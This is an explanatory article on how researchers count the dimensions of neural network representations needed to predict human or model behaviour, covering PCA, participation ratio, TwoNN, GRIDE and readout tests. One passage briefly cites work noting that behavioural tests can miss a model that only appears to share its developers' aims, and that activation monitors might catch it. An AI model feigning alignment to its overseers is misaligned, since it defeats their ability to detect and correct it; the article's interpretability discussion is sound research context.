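# How many dimensions of a model's representations are needed to predict behaviour, and what a low number shows

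## Representations, behavioural tasks and dimensions

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a layer are its activations, and the full list for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A representation of a single photograph or sentence often contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Psychologists and AI researchers use representations to predict behaviour, such as how similar people find two photographs or which answer a language model gives. Often, a few well-chosen directions predict the behaviour almost as well as the full list. What this shows depends on where the numbers come from, what counts as a dimension, and whose behaviour the researchers are predicting.

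### From a picture or a sentence to a vector

Much of the work on images uses convolutional neural networks, which Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) describe in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*. Small filters slide across the image, and each produces a map of how strongly a local pattern, such as an edge, appears at each place. Pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 patch. Deeper filters work on the output of earlier ones and respond to more complex patterns, up to whole objects. Layers near the end are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Jha and colleagues take their representations from one of these layers in VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs. The layer has 4,096 units, so it represents each photograph as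 a vector (an ordered list) of 4,096 numbers. The length of this vector is called the ambient dimension. The network's designers fixed it before training, so it does not depend on what the network learned.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector as a running total, called the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token alone. Each layer then adds the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a small network, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer.

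A sentence has many tokens, so researchers who want one vector per sentence must choose how to get it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the last layer's activations at the first token, which gives vectors of 384 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) averages the last layer's activations over all tokens when extracting features from the open model Llama 3.1. Two studies of the same model can therefore count the dimensions of quite different vectors.

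### Directions and principal components

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one per axis, and a point's position along the direction is the weighted sum of its coordinates. Each unit corresponds to a direction whose only nonzero weight is on that unit's axis, but the informative directions need not line up with single units. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the axes, so a concept may lie along any direction.

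The standard example of a linear representation comes from word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female direction to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding, along with evidence that the pattern doesn't always hold. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the problems in one analogy test but under 30% in a larger one, and some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Finding that six dimensions predict some behaviour also doesn't show that the network has six relevant features. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as plausible but unproven, a network represents many more features than its space has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

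Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to pick out a few directions from many. In a network with only two units, a hundred photographs can be plotted as points, with the first unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. If each unit's activation has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the two tend to rise and fall together, and the points form a long, thin cloud tilted at 45 degrees. PCA finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, here the long axis, and that is the first principal component (PC). The second PC is perpendicular to it, along the short axis. The variance is 1.9 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one, so a single number for each photograph, its position along the first PC, captures 95% of the total variance. With 4,096 units, PCA works the same way, finding one perpendicular direction after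 another, each with as much of the remaining variance as possible.

But a component that accounts for little of the variance can still carry the information that matters. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) apply the method to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from early mammals. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and reflects overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and reflects shape, roughly how long a tooth is for its height and width. The teeth fall into two groups, one of them probably a single species, and the shape component mainly separates them. Keeping only the first component would therefore discard most of the information that separates the groups. For this reason, some researchers prefer supervised reduction, which chooses directions by how well they predict the behaviour. Jha and colleagues note that PCA, which takes no account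 of behaviour, may overstate how many dimensions a prediction requires.

### The behaviours

The simplest task is the pairwise similarity rating. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, assembled six sets of 120 photographs (animals, fruits, furniture and so on) and had people rate the similarity of every pair within a set from 0 to 10. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings. To predict a rating, they take the inner product of the two photographs' vectors, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. They then improve the prediction by fitting a weight for each coordinate, leaving the network unchanged. This fitted step is a readout, a simple and usually linear model that predicts behaviour from a representation.

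In category choices, people assign each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Jha and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. The readout compares a new photograph's vector with either the average vector for each category or the vectors of stored examples from it.

In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and chooses the one least like the other two. The third item provides context for comparing the other two, so a cat and a dog look more alike next to a car than next to a wolf. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection, with 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Even that is a small sample of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

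A preference comparison is a judgement about which of two things is better. Freire and colleagues use pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, somebody eats either an apple or a Tide pod (a laundry detergent capsule), and it turns out to be sour.

In all of these the behaviour is human, but it can also be a model's. Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer models have since overtaken, and collected 4.7 million choices from each. A language model's answers to multiple-choice questions also count as behaviour.

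### One odd-one-out trial

Take three items with invented two-number representations: cat (2, 0), dog (1.5, 0.5) and car (0.5, 2). The predicted odd one out is whichever item does not belong to the most similar pair. To turn similarities into probabilities, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use a standard formula:

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

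Here $S_{bc}$ is the inner product of the vectors for items b and c, and T is a temperature that sets how decisive the choices are. With T = 1, the calculation for the trial is as follows.

| Pair | Inner product | Exponential | Item left out | Probability that it is the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.00 | 20.09 | car | 0.70 |
| dog, car | 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75 | 5.75 | cat | 0.20 |
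| cat, car | 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.00 | 2.72 | dog | 0.10 |

The prediction is "car". A lower temperature would raise the 0.70 towards 1 and a higher one would lower it towards one third, but neither would change the prediction.

If we delete the second number from every vector, the inner products become 3.00, 0.75 and 1.00. The prediction is still "car", so one dimension is enough for this trial. But a trial with the car, the dog and a van at (0.4, 1.8) needs both dimensions. With both numbers, car and van are by far the closest pair (3.80) and the dog is the odd one out. With only the first number, car and dog become the closest pair (0.75, against 0.20 for car and van), and the prediction switches to the van. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on both the representation and the set of trials, and a narrow set of trials can make the number look small.

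### Accuracy, chance and the noise ceiling

For choices, predictive accuracy is the share of trials on which the predicted choice matches the actual one, measured on trials not used to fit the readout. For ratings, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is one in three for odd-one-out choices, one in two for a balanced set of preference comparisons, and one in ten for ten equally common categories.

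No predictor can match every human odd-one-out choice, because people disagree. The best score any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. Avitan and Golan estimate it from 1,000 triplets that 30 people each judged. For each triplet, they check whether each person's answer matches the majority vote of the other 29. The answers match 67.8% of the time, so a readout that predicts 64% of human choices is close to the ceiling.

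The ceiling depends on whose consistency it measures. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the answers agreed about 86% of the time. They regard that figure as an upper bound because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials after the original. Even so, much of the apparent noise seems to come from stable differences between people, which a single set of predictions for everybody cannot capture. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the same prompts at least 14 times each and estimated its ceiling at 65.1%.

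Scores expressed as a share of the ceiling can mislead because they include the accuracy that guessing would achieve. A 66-dimensional description that Du and colleagues fitted to ChatGPT-3.5's choices predicts 56.7% of them, which is 87% of the ceiling, but guessing alone would reach 51% of the ceiling. The description achieves about 74% of the possible improvement over chance (23.4 of 31.8 percentage points). Any threshold defined as a share of raw accuracy has the same problem.

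### Occupied, needed and used

Three different counts go by the name of dimensionality, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One measure is the number of dimensions that the representations occupy, which depends on their geometry and not on behaviour. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use the example of points on a ring. The ring's intrinsic dimension is one, because the angle alone locates every point. But a flat ring spans two linear dimensions, and a warped ring spans three or more. They report that the activity of cells that track head direction in mice forms such a ring, twisted through many more dimensions than one.

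Another measure of dimensionality is the number of dimensions a readout needs to predict a given behaviour. A linear readout never needs more linear dimensions than the representations span, and it may need far fewer, since people's judgments may vary with only a small part of what the network represents. The experimenter chooses the behaviour and fits the readout, so the count describes information available in the representation. Jazayeri and Ostojic, writing about brains, see no a priori reason to assume that the system under study relies on the experimenter's decoder.

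The last is the number of dimensions that the model itself uses to produce its output. To measure this, researchers have to change the representation inside the running model and see how the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did so with an image transformer that they had trained to count shapes. In the middle layers, a linear readout could recover the count from the model's summary token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in the summary token from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In those same layers, the readout recovered the count poorly from the vectors at the shapes' own positions, but swapping those vectors flipped the answer. How well a linear readout recovers information from part of a network therefore doesn't show whether the output depends on that part.

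The same gap appears in language models. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear readout of the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) comes closest to testing dimension counts directly, using a network that steers an agent along a track. Four PCs were enough to track the agent's location. But the agent performed its task worse when the researchers held the remaining PCs fixed, so the smaller components contributed something to the task that the location readout did not reveal.

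A low number is even weaker evidence of how many dimensions a model uses when the behaviour being predicted is people's rather than the model's own. VGG-19, for example, was trained to classify photographs, not to rate their similarity. Finding that a handful of its dimensions predict people's similarity ratings doesn't show how many it uses to classify.

### Why researchers count

Psychologists have to infer mental representations from what people do. A network's vectors are a candidate description of these representations, and the network can produce a vector for any new photograph, but nobody can make sense of 4,096 numbers at once. Jha and colleagues suggest that people may rely on only a small subset of the network's features. If so, researchers could isolate those features, inspect them one at a time and compare them with brain recordings.

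Predicting behaviour well is weaker evidence than it seems that a model shares the representations behind that behaviour, because a flexible enough readout can make the wrong model fit best. Avitan and Golan generated artificial odd-one-out choices from each of 20 image networks, then fitted all 20 to each set of choices with a flexible linear readout. Even with millions of trials, the network that had produced the choices predicted them best less than 80% of the time.

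Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI systems, have a more practical interest in the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues argue that tests of outward behaviour can miss serious failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and they review attempts to monitor and steer models through their activations. If a few directions carry the relevant information, a monitor could track just a few numbers. For steering, the directions must also affect the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested both properties in four language models, using relations between a concept and its parent category. Linear methods recovered the relations in all four, but in Qwen3 14B, changing the representation along the recovered directions often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

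## Ways to measure how many dimensions a representation has

Some measures of dimensionality need no behavioural data. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the model and collects the vectors from one layer. One family of measures describes how evenly the vectors' variance is spread across their principal components. Another estimates the vectors' intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. For the same vectors, the first can give a value of 100 and the second a value of 1.

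### Variance along the principal components

PCA assigns each component a variance. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose a set of representations has three PCs, with eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1. The cumulative variance explained by the first k components is their share of the total:

$$V(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}$$

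Here $\lambda_i$ is the i-th largest eigenvalue and d is the number of components. The first component explains 90% of the variance and the first two explain 99%, so two components are needed to reach 95%. The number needed depends on the threshold, since one component is enough for 90% but all three are needed for 99.5%.

The participation ratio (PR) needs no threshold:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{90^2+9^2+1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{8{,}182}\approx 1.22$$

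If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain why researchers prefer it to the rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue. An extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. They also cite earlier work in which, for a participation ratio of 10, for example, the ten largest components typically explained 70–80% of the variance. The ratio therefore tends to be lower than the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

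Effective rank uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. Each eigenvalue is first converted to its share of the total, $p_i$, which gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in the example:

$$ER=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)=\exp(0.095+0.217+0.046)\approx 1.43$$

Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007), but they computed it from a matrix's singular values. If the matrix holds the centred representations themselves, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues above, and the effective rank is about 2.17. Two papers can therefore report different effective ranks for the same data.

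Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when it is the same along all of them. Between these extremes, effective rank is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. If we add 100 eigenvalues of 0.1 to the example, they hold only 9% of the total variance, but the effective rank doubles from 1.43 to 2.85, while the participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.48. The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance rises from 2 to 48.

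Researchers usually subtract the average vector from every representation before computing any of these measures. Otherwise the direction of the average can dominate the eigenvalues, as it did for the embeddings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and the results mostly reflect what all the vectors have in common.

### Points on a curve

Eigenvalues measure variance along straight lines, so they do not show that a circle has an intrinsic dimension of only 1. For points spaced evenly around a circle, PCA finds two components that each explain half the variance.

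A curve can also coil through many dimensions. Let t run from 0 to 2π, and give each point the 100 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t, sin 50t. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, because t alone fixes the position of every point. But the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so all 100 eigenvalues are the same and PCA needs 95 components to explain 95% of the variance.

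The intrinsic dimension can also be the larger number. If the points with eigenvalues 90, 9 and 1 form a solid cloud, they vary independently in three directions, so the intrinsic dimension is 3.

| Set of points | Components for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cloud, eigenvalues 90, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 3 |
| The same with 100 more eigenvalues of 0.1 | 48 | 1.48 | 2.85 | 103 |
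| Circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Curve coiled through 100 dimensions | 95 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

These numbers don't measure how many dimensions a behaviour requires, because the information that matters may lie in a component that accounts for little of the variance, as with the fossil teeth.

### TwoNN

Researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension of a curved surface from the distances between nearby points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and second-nearest neighbour, $r_2$.

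The method relies on how quickly volume grows with distance. Take one point and draw a ball around it that just reaches its second-nearest neighbour. If the points in this region are spread evenly over d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A ball with half the radius has $1/2^d$ of the volume. The chance that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second is therefore 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and about 1 in 1,000 in ten dimensions. In general, for the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ and any $x\geq 1$,

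$$P(\mu>x)=x^{-d}$$

The formula does not depend on the density of the points, so density can vary across the dataset as long as it is roughly constant between each point and its second-nearest neighbour. Computing the estimate takes five steps.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of points.
2. For each point, find $r_1$ and $r_2$.
3. Divide to get the ratio μ.
4. Sort the ratios, and for each one find F, the share of points whose ratio is no larger.
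5. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d.

Facco and colleagues tested this on 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. A few extreme ratios can tilt the line, so they leave out the largest 10%. Leaving these out made no difference for the Swiss roll, but it raised the estimate for a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers from 6.05 to 22.16.

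There is also a formula that replaces the line fit, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, derive by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat d=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\mu_i}$$

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2, the natural logarithms add up to 1.64, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.64, or about 2.4.

### GRIDE and the size of the neighbourhood

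TwoNN uses only each point's nearest neighbours, and small random errors can make up most of the distance to them. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. On subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the expected estimate of 2. In larger subsets the neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. In very small subsets it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line. More data can therefore move the estimate further from the number of directions that matter.

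Denti and colleagues' method, GRIDE, widens the neighbourhood without throwing points away. It compares the distances to two more remote neighbours, the $n_1$-th and the $n_2$-th, usually with $n_2$ twice $n_1$. Under the same assumption of even density, the ratio μ of the larger distance to the smaller has the probability density

$$f(\mu)=\frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1}$$

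where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal 1. With $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$, this is the TwoNN model. For other choices, a computer searches for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The wider neighbourhood has a cost, since the density must now be roughly constant over a larger region.

As a test, Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 noisy points along a spiral in three dimensions. Without the noise, one number would specify each point's position, so the correct number of dimensions is 1. The estimates were as follows.

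| Method | Neighbours compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 |
| GRIDE | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| GRIDE | 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| GRIDE | 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 |

The confidence interval around the estimate of 1.56 was only 1.557 to 1.562, although the true value was 1. These intervals account for sampling error but not for error from a badly chosen neighbourhood.

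Nobody knows the correct number of dimensions for a real network, so researchers look for a plateau, a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate stays about the same. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) chose GRIDE's scale in this way for each model it tested. Some data have a clear plateau. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) sampled 50,000 points from a two-dimensional distribution and added noise in a third direction. GRIDE gave about 2.85 when the distances between neighbours were about the typical size of the noise, then levelled off at about 2 as the distances grew. The estimate for the spiral, however, was still falling at the widest neighbourhood in the table, which covers almost a third of the points, so somebody who didn't know the answer would have had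 little reason to stop at that size.

### Too few inputs

A small sample limits the participation ratio in a simple way: 50 centred vectors can span at most 49 dimensions, whatever the model. Chun and colleagues worked out the approximate size of the error. For P inputs and Q recorded units, if the true participation ratio is γ,

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

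The approximation assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that the vectors have similar lengths. With a true value of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, the right-hand side is 0.035, so the sample gives about 29.

The participation ratio's numerator and denominator are both averages of products of activations. The error arises because, in a small sample, many of these products contain the same input or unit twice, which makes their factors correlated and shifts the average. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over products whose inputs and units are all different. In simulations where the true participation ratio was 50, its estimates stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

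Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region, so they need to correct for both P and Q. In a language model every unit is available, and only the inputs are limited. Chun and colleagues ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through Llama 3, which has 4,096 units per layer. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low. It still showed the overall rise and fall across layers but hid finer differences. This is expected from the formula, since with 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 100 would come out as roughly 24 and 32.

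Nearest-neighbour methods have a different problem with small samples. The average TwoNN ratio in d dimensions is d/(d − 1), which is 2 for two dimensions, 1.02 for 51 and 1.01 for 101, so telling 51 dimensions from 101 depends on a difference of 0.01. The number of points needed to fill a space evenly also grows exponentially with its dimension, so in high dimensions the assumption of even density fails and the estimates are usually too low. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019) describes all estimators then available as unreliable when each neighbourhood contains too few points.

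Chun and colleagues also apply their correction to small neighbourhoods, each made up of the points within a set distance of a chosen point. On noisy simulated data, this recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high. This method takes more computing than TwoNN, and the correction for noise requires two separate measurements of each input.

### Whether the estimates track intrinsic dimension

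Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue against even using the estimates for comparisons between layers, which could still be valid if every estimate were too low in the same way. Nearly all the operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, which means they can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor. A Lipschitz operation can bend or flatten a surface but cannot increase its dimension, so the intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet estimates from TwoNN and GRIDE rise over the early layers of many networks. Schulte and Rügamer found this rise with GRIDE in three language models, using 10,000 prompts.

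A language model's vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. Their representations therefore form a finite set of points, which has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero.

Both arguments concern the limit in which the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. Facco and colleagues had set that limit aside as irrelevant in practice. Their example is a molecule with N atoms, whose possible shapes have 3N dimensions in the limit. Most of those directions allow hardly any movement, and they wanted to count only the few that allow more. If points barely differ along some direction, a network layer can stretch it until the differences matter at the scale of the neighbourhood. The estimate then rises, although the limiting dimension stays the same. So Schulte and Rügamer's proof rules out treating a GRIDE value as the dimension of an underlying surface, but the value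 can still describe how the points are arranged at one scale.

Across layers, GRIDE values rise and fall together with the entropy of the eigenvalues, the quantity behind effective rank. Schulte and Rügamer therefore also suggest that GRIDE, although designed for curved surfaces, may mostly reflect how evenly the variance is divided among straight directions. The evidence is this similarity across layers, but the coiled curve above shows that the two quantities can differ enormously in principle.

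### A few very large coordinates

Language models often have a few coordinates with far larger activations than the rest. PCA ranks directions by variance, so if those large activations also vary a lot, they can make thousands of other coordinates look negligible. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the participation-ratio formula to the activation energy in each coordinate instead of to eigenvalues. In the extreme case it describes, one coordinate holds all the energy and the result is 1, however wide the layer is.

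Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found something similar in real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 90% or even 95% of the variance, and the number rose again in the last layers. The drop coincided with huge individual activations, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Linear readouts from the middle layers still identified a word's grammatical form, such as singular or plural, with accuracy near 90% or above for English, even though this information made up almost none of the variance. A low count based on variance is therefore poor evidence that a layer represents only a few things.

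The problem is more serious in some models than in others. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17%, and the top five held about 19%. One way to check is to cap the values in those five coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean and recompute the measures, as that paper did.

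### Local and global estimates in language models

The size of the neighbourhood also matters in language models because representations of the same word tend to cluster. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built eleven datasets of 10,000 text passages, each passage ending in a noun. One dataset used a single noun in 10,000 different contexts, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the others fell in between. They ran GRIDE on the final token's representations, comparing each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its (k/2)-th.

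If each noun appears more than k times, both neighbours can be other occurrences of the same noun. The estimate is then local and describes how the representation of one word changes with context. If each noun appears no more than k/2 times, both neighbours must belong to other nouns, and the estimate is global, describing how different words are arranged. With N passages and n different nouns, each noun appears N/n times, so the change begins at

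$$n=\frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 passages, the formula predicts the switch at 625 nouns when k is 16 and at about 78 when k is 128. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the switch occurred where predicted in all eight models tested. The clusters are looser in late layers, where only 20–40% of a point's neighbours shared its word in the most varied datasets.

Local estimates of intrinsic dimension were higher for datasets with fewer nouns, while global estimates were higher for datasets with more nouns. The increase in global estimates levelled off, and at k = 512 the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same.

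This can reverse a study's result. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 examples of each and k = 128. Nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so each noun appeared about four times on average and each preposition more than 200 times. This made the noun estimate global and the preposition estimate mostly local. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result therefore does not show that the model represents nouns' meanings more richly.

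Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the length of the inputs. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, used TwoNN on six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each dataset's peak intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension, though the exact size of that gap means little because the estimators are known to come out low in high dimensions. The peak was highest for 100-word passages and lowest for sentences of about 8 to 13 words, so they rely on comparisons between closely matched sentences, such as pairs that differ only in whether "and" or "that" joins the clauses.

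A single figure for a whole dataset also hides differences between inputs. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of dimensions separately for each text excerpt, using its nearest neighbours in a fixed set of 15,000 other excerpts. In three language models, the estimates varied widely within a layer. In the middle layers, 46 features of the text, such as sentence length and the mix of nouns and verbs, accounted for 44% to 55% of this variation. Each neighbourhood contained 1,000 excerpts, one fifteenth of the reference set, because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable results. Domenichelli and colleagues caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local.

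## How a test of dimensions needed is run

The measures so far describe only how a representation's points lie in space. To find how many dimensions are needed to predict a behaviour, researchers reduce the representation to k dimensions, predict the behaviour from those k numbers alone, and look for the smallest k that predicts about as well as the full vector. This number depends on the representation and the behaviour, but also on how the researchers choose the dimensions and how close to the full vector's accuracy they require the prediction to be. Those two choices can change the number by a factor of ten.

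### The steps

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs. For each one, the researcher has a network's representation, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and people's average ratings on 50 scales.

1. Split the photographs into a training set of 800 and a test set of 200.
2. Using only the training photographs, find an ordered list of directions, either with PCA or with a method that takes the ratings into account.
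3. Keep the first k directions, and replace each photograph's vector with its k positions along them.
4. Fit a new readout from these k numbers to the training ratings.
5. Predict the ratings of the test photographs and score the predictions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fit one more readout to the full vectors for comparison.
7. Plot the score against k, and report the smallest k that reaches a chosen share, such as 95%, of the full vectors' score.

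Step 4 matters because the remaining dimensions can partly replace the removed ones. If the values along two directions rise and fall together, a readout that loses one direction can put more weight on the other.

The test items also have to be independent of the training items. With similarity ratings, holding out some pairs isn't enough, because the same photograph can appear in both a training pair and a test pair. With speech or brain recordings, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a random shuffle puts near-copies of the test items into the training set. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025) showed that some published results on how well language models predict brain activity relied on such shuffled splits.

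If a researcher tries many values of k and reports the best test score, the test items are no longer new, because they were used to choose k. The usual solution is cross-validation, which rotates the items held out for testing. Researchers can also run it within the training set to choose settings such as k. This is hard with small datasets. Jha and colleagues had only 120 photographs in each set, so they used the same photographs to choose one of their readout's settings and to measure the readout's accuracy, though in separate rounds of cross-validation.

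Putting the reduced vector back into the running network, known as in-model projection, is a separate test.

### High variance and predictive value

For the points with eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1, the choice in step 2 can change the count from 1 to 3. Suppose people's ratings depend only on an item's position along the third PC. The first two PCs keep 99% of the variance, but a readout from them predicts none of the variation in ratings (R² = 0). Adding the third PC raises R² to 1, so the PCA count is 3, the highest possible. A supervised reduction of the same representation, fitted to the same ratings, selects the third PC first, so its count is 1.

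Real language models give a nearly as extreme example. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran sentences in ten languages through 21 models. In many layers of Qwen3-8B and several others, two PCs held 98% of the variance. A readout from those two PCs identified a sentence's language no better than chance, while a readout from all the remaining directions was right 96–99% of the time. A sentence's language is a property of the input, not a behaviour, but the same could happen with any behaviour that depends on the language.

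This had already distorted the results of one method for measuring whether models represent different languages in a shared space. The method keeps enough PCs for 98% of the variance, then checks whether tokens from one language look as if they belong to another. In these layers, the results showed a great deal of sharing, but they could hardly have shown the languages to be separate, because PCA had removed the information about language before the comparison.

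However, the useful directions are often among the leading principal components. Statisticians had long noticed that the quantity to be predicted tends to correlate strongly with the leading components of the predictors for no apparent logical reason, and *On principal components and regression* offers a probabilistic explanation. PCA is therefore a reasonable starting point, but needing many components to predict a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour depends on many things.

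Not every test finds that a few dimensions are enough. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) represented sentences by averaging 300-dimensional word vectors, then tested these averages on nine classification tasks. Accuracy levelled off at around 200 principal components, two thirds of the original 300 dimensions.

### Why one rating needs only one dimension

When the behaviour is a single number, such as a pleasantness rating, a linear readout has the form

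$$\hat y=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{4096}x_{4096}$$

where the x's are the photograph's coordinates and the w's are fitted weights. The weights define a direction, and the weighted sum is the photograph's position along it, up to a scaling factor. If we keep that position and throw away everything else, the prediction is exactly the same. One supervised dimension is therefore always enough to match a linear readout of a single number, whether the readout is excellent or useless, and whatever network the vectors came from. A finding that one dimension predicts pleasantness as well as all 4,096 is a fact about linear readouts and tells us nothing about the network.

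The same applies to preference comparisons if the readout gives each item a score and predicts that people will choose the item with the higher one. The limit rises when there are several outputs. Predicting 50 ratings takes at most 50 supervised dimensions, because each rating's readout contributes one direction. A linear classifier with ten categories needs at most nine, since its choice depends only on the differences between the ten scores.

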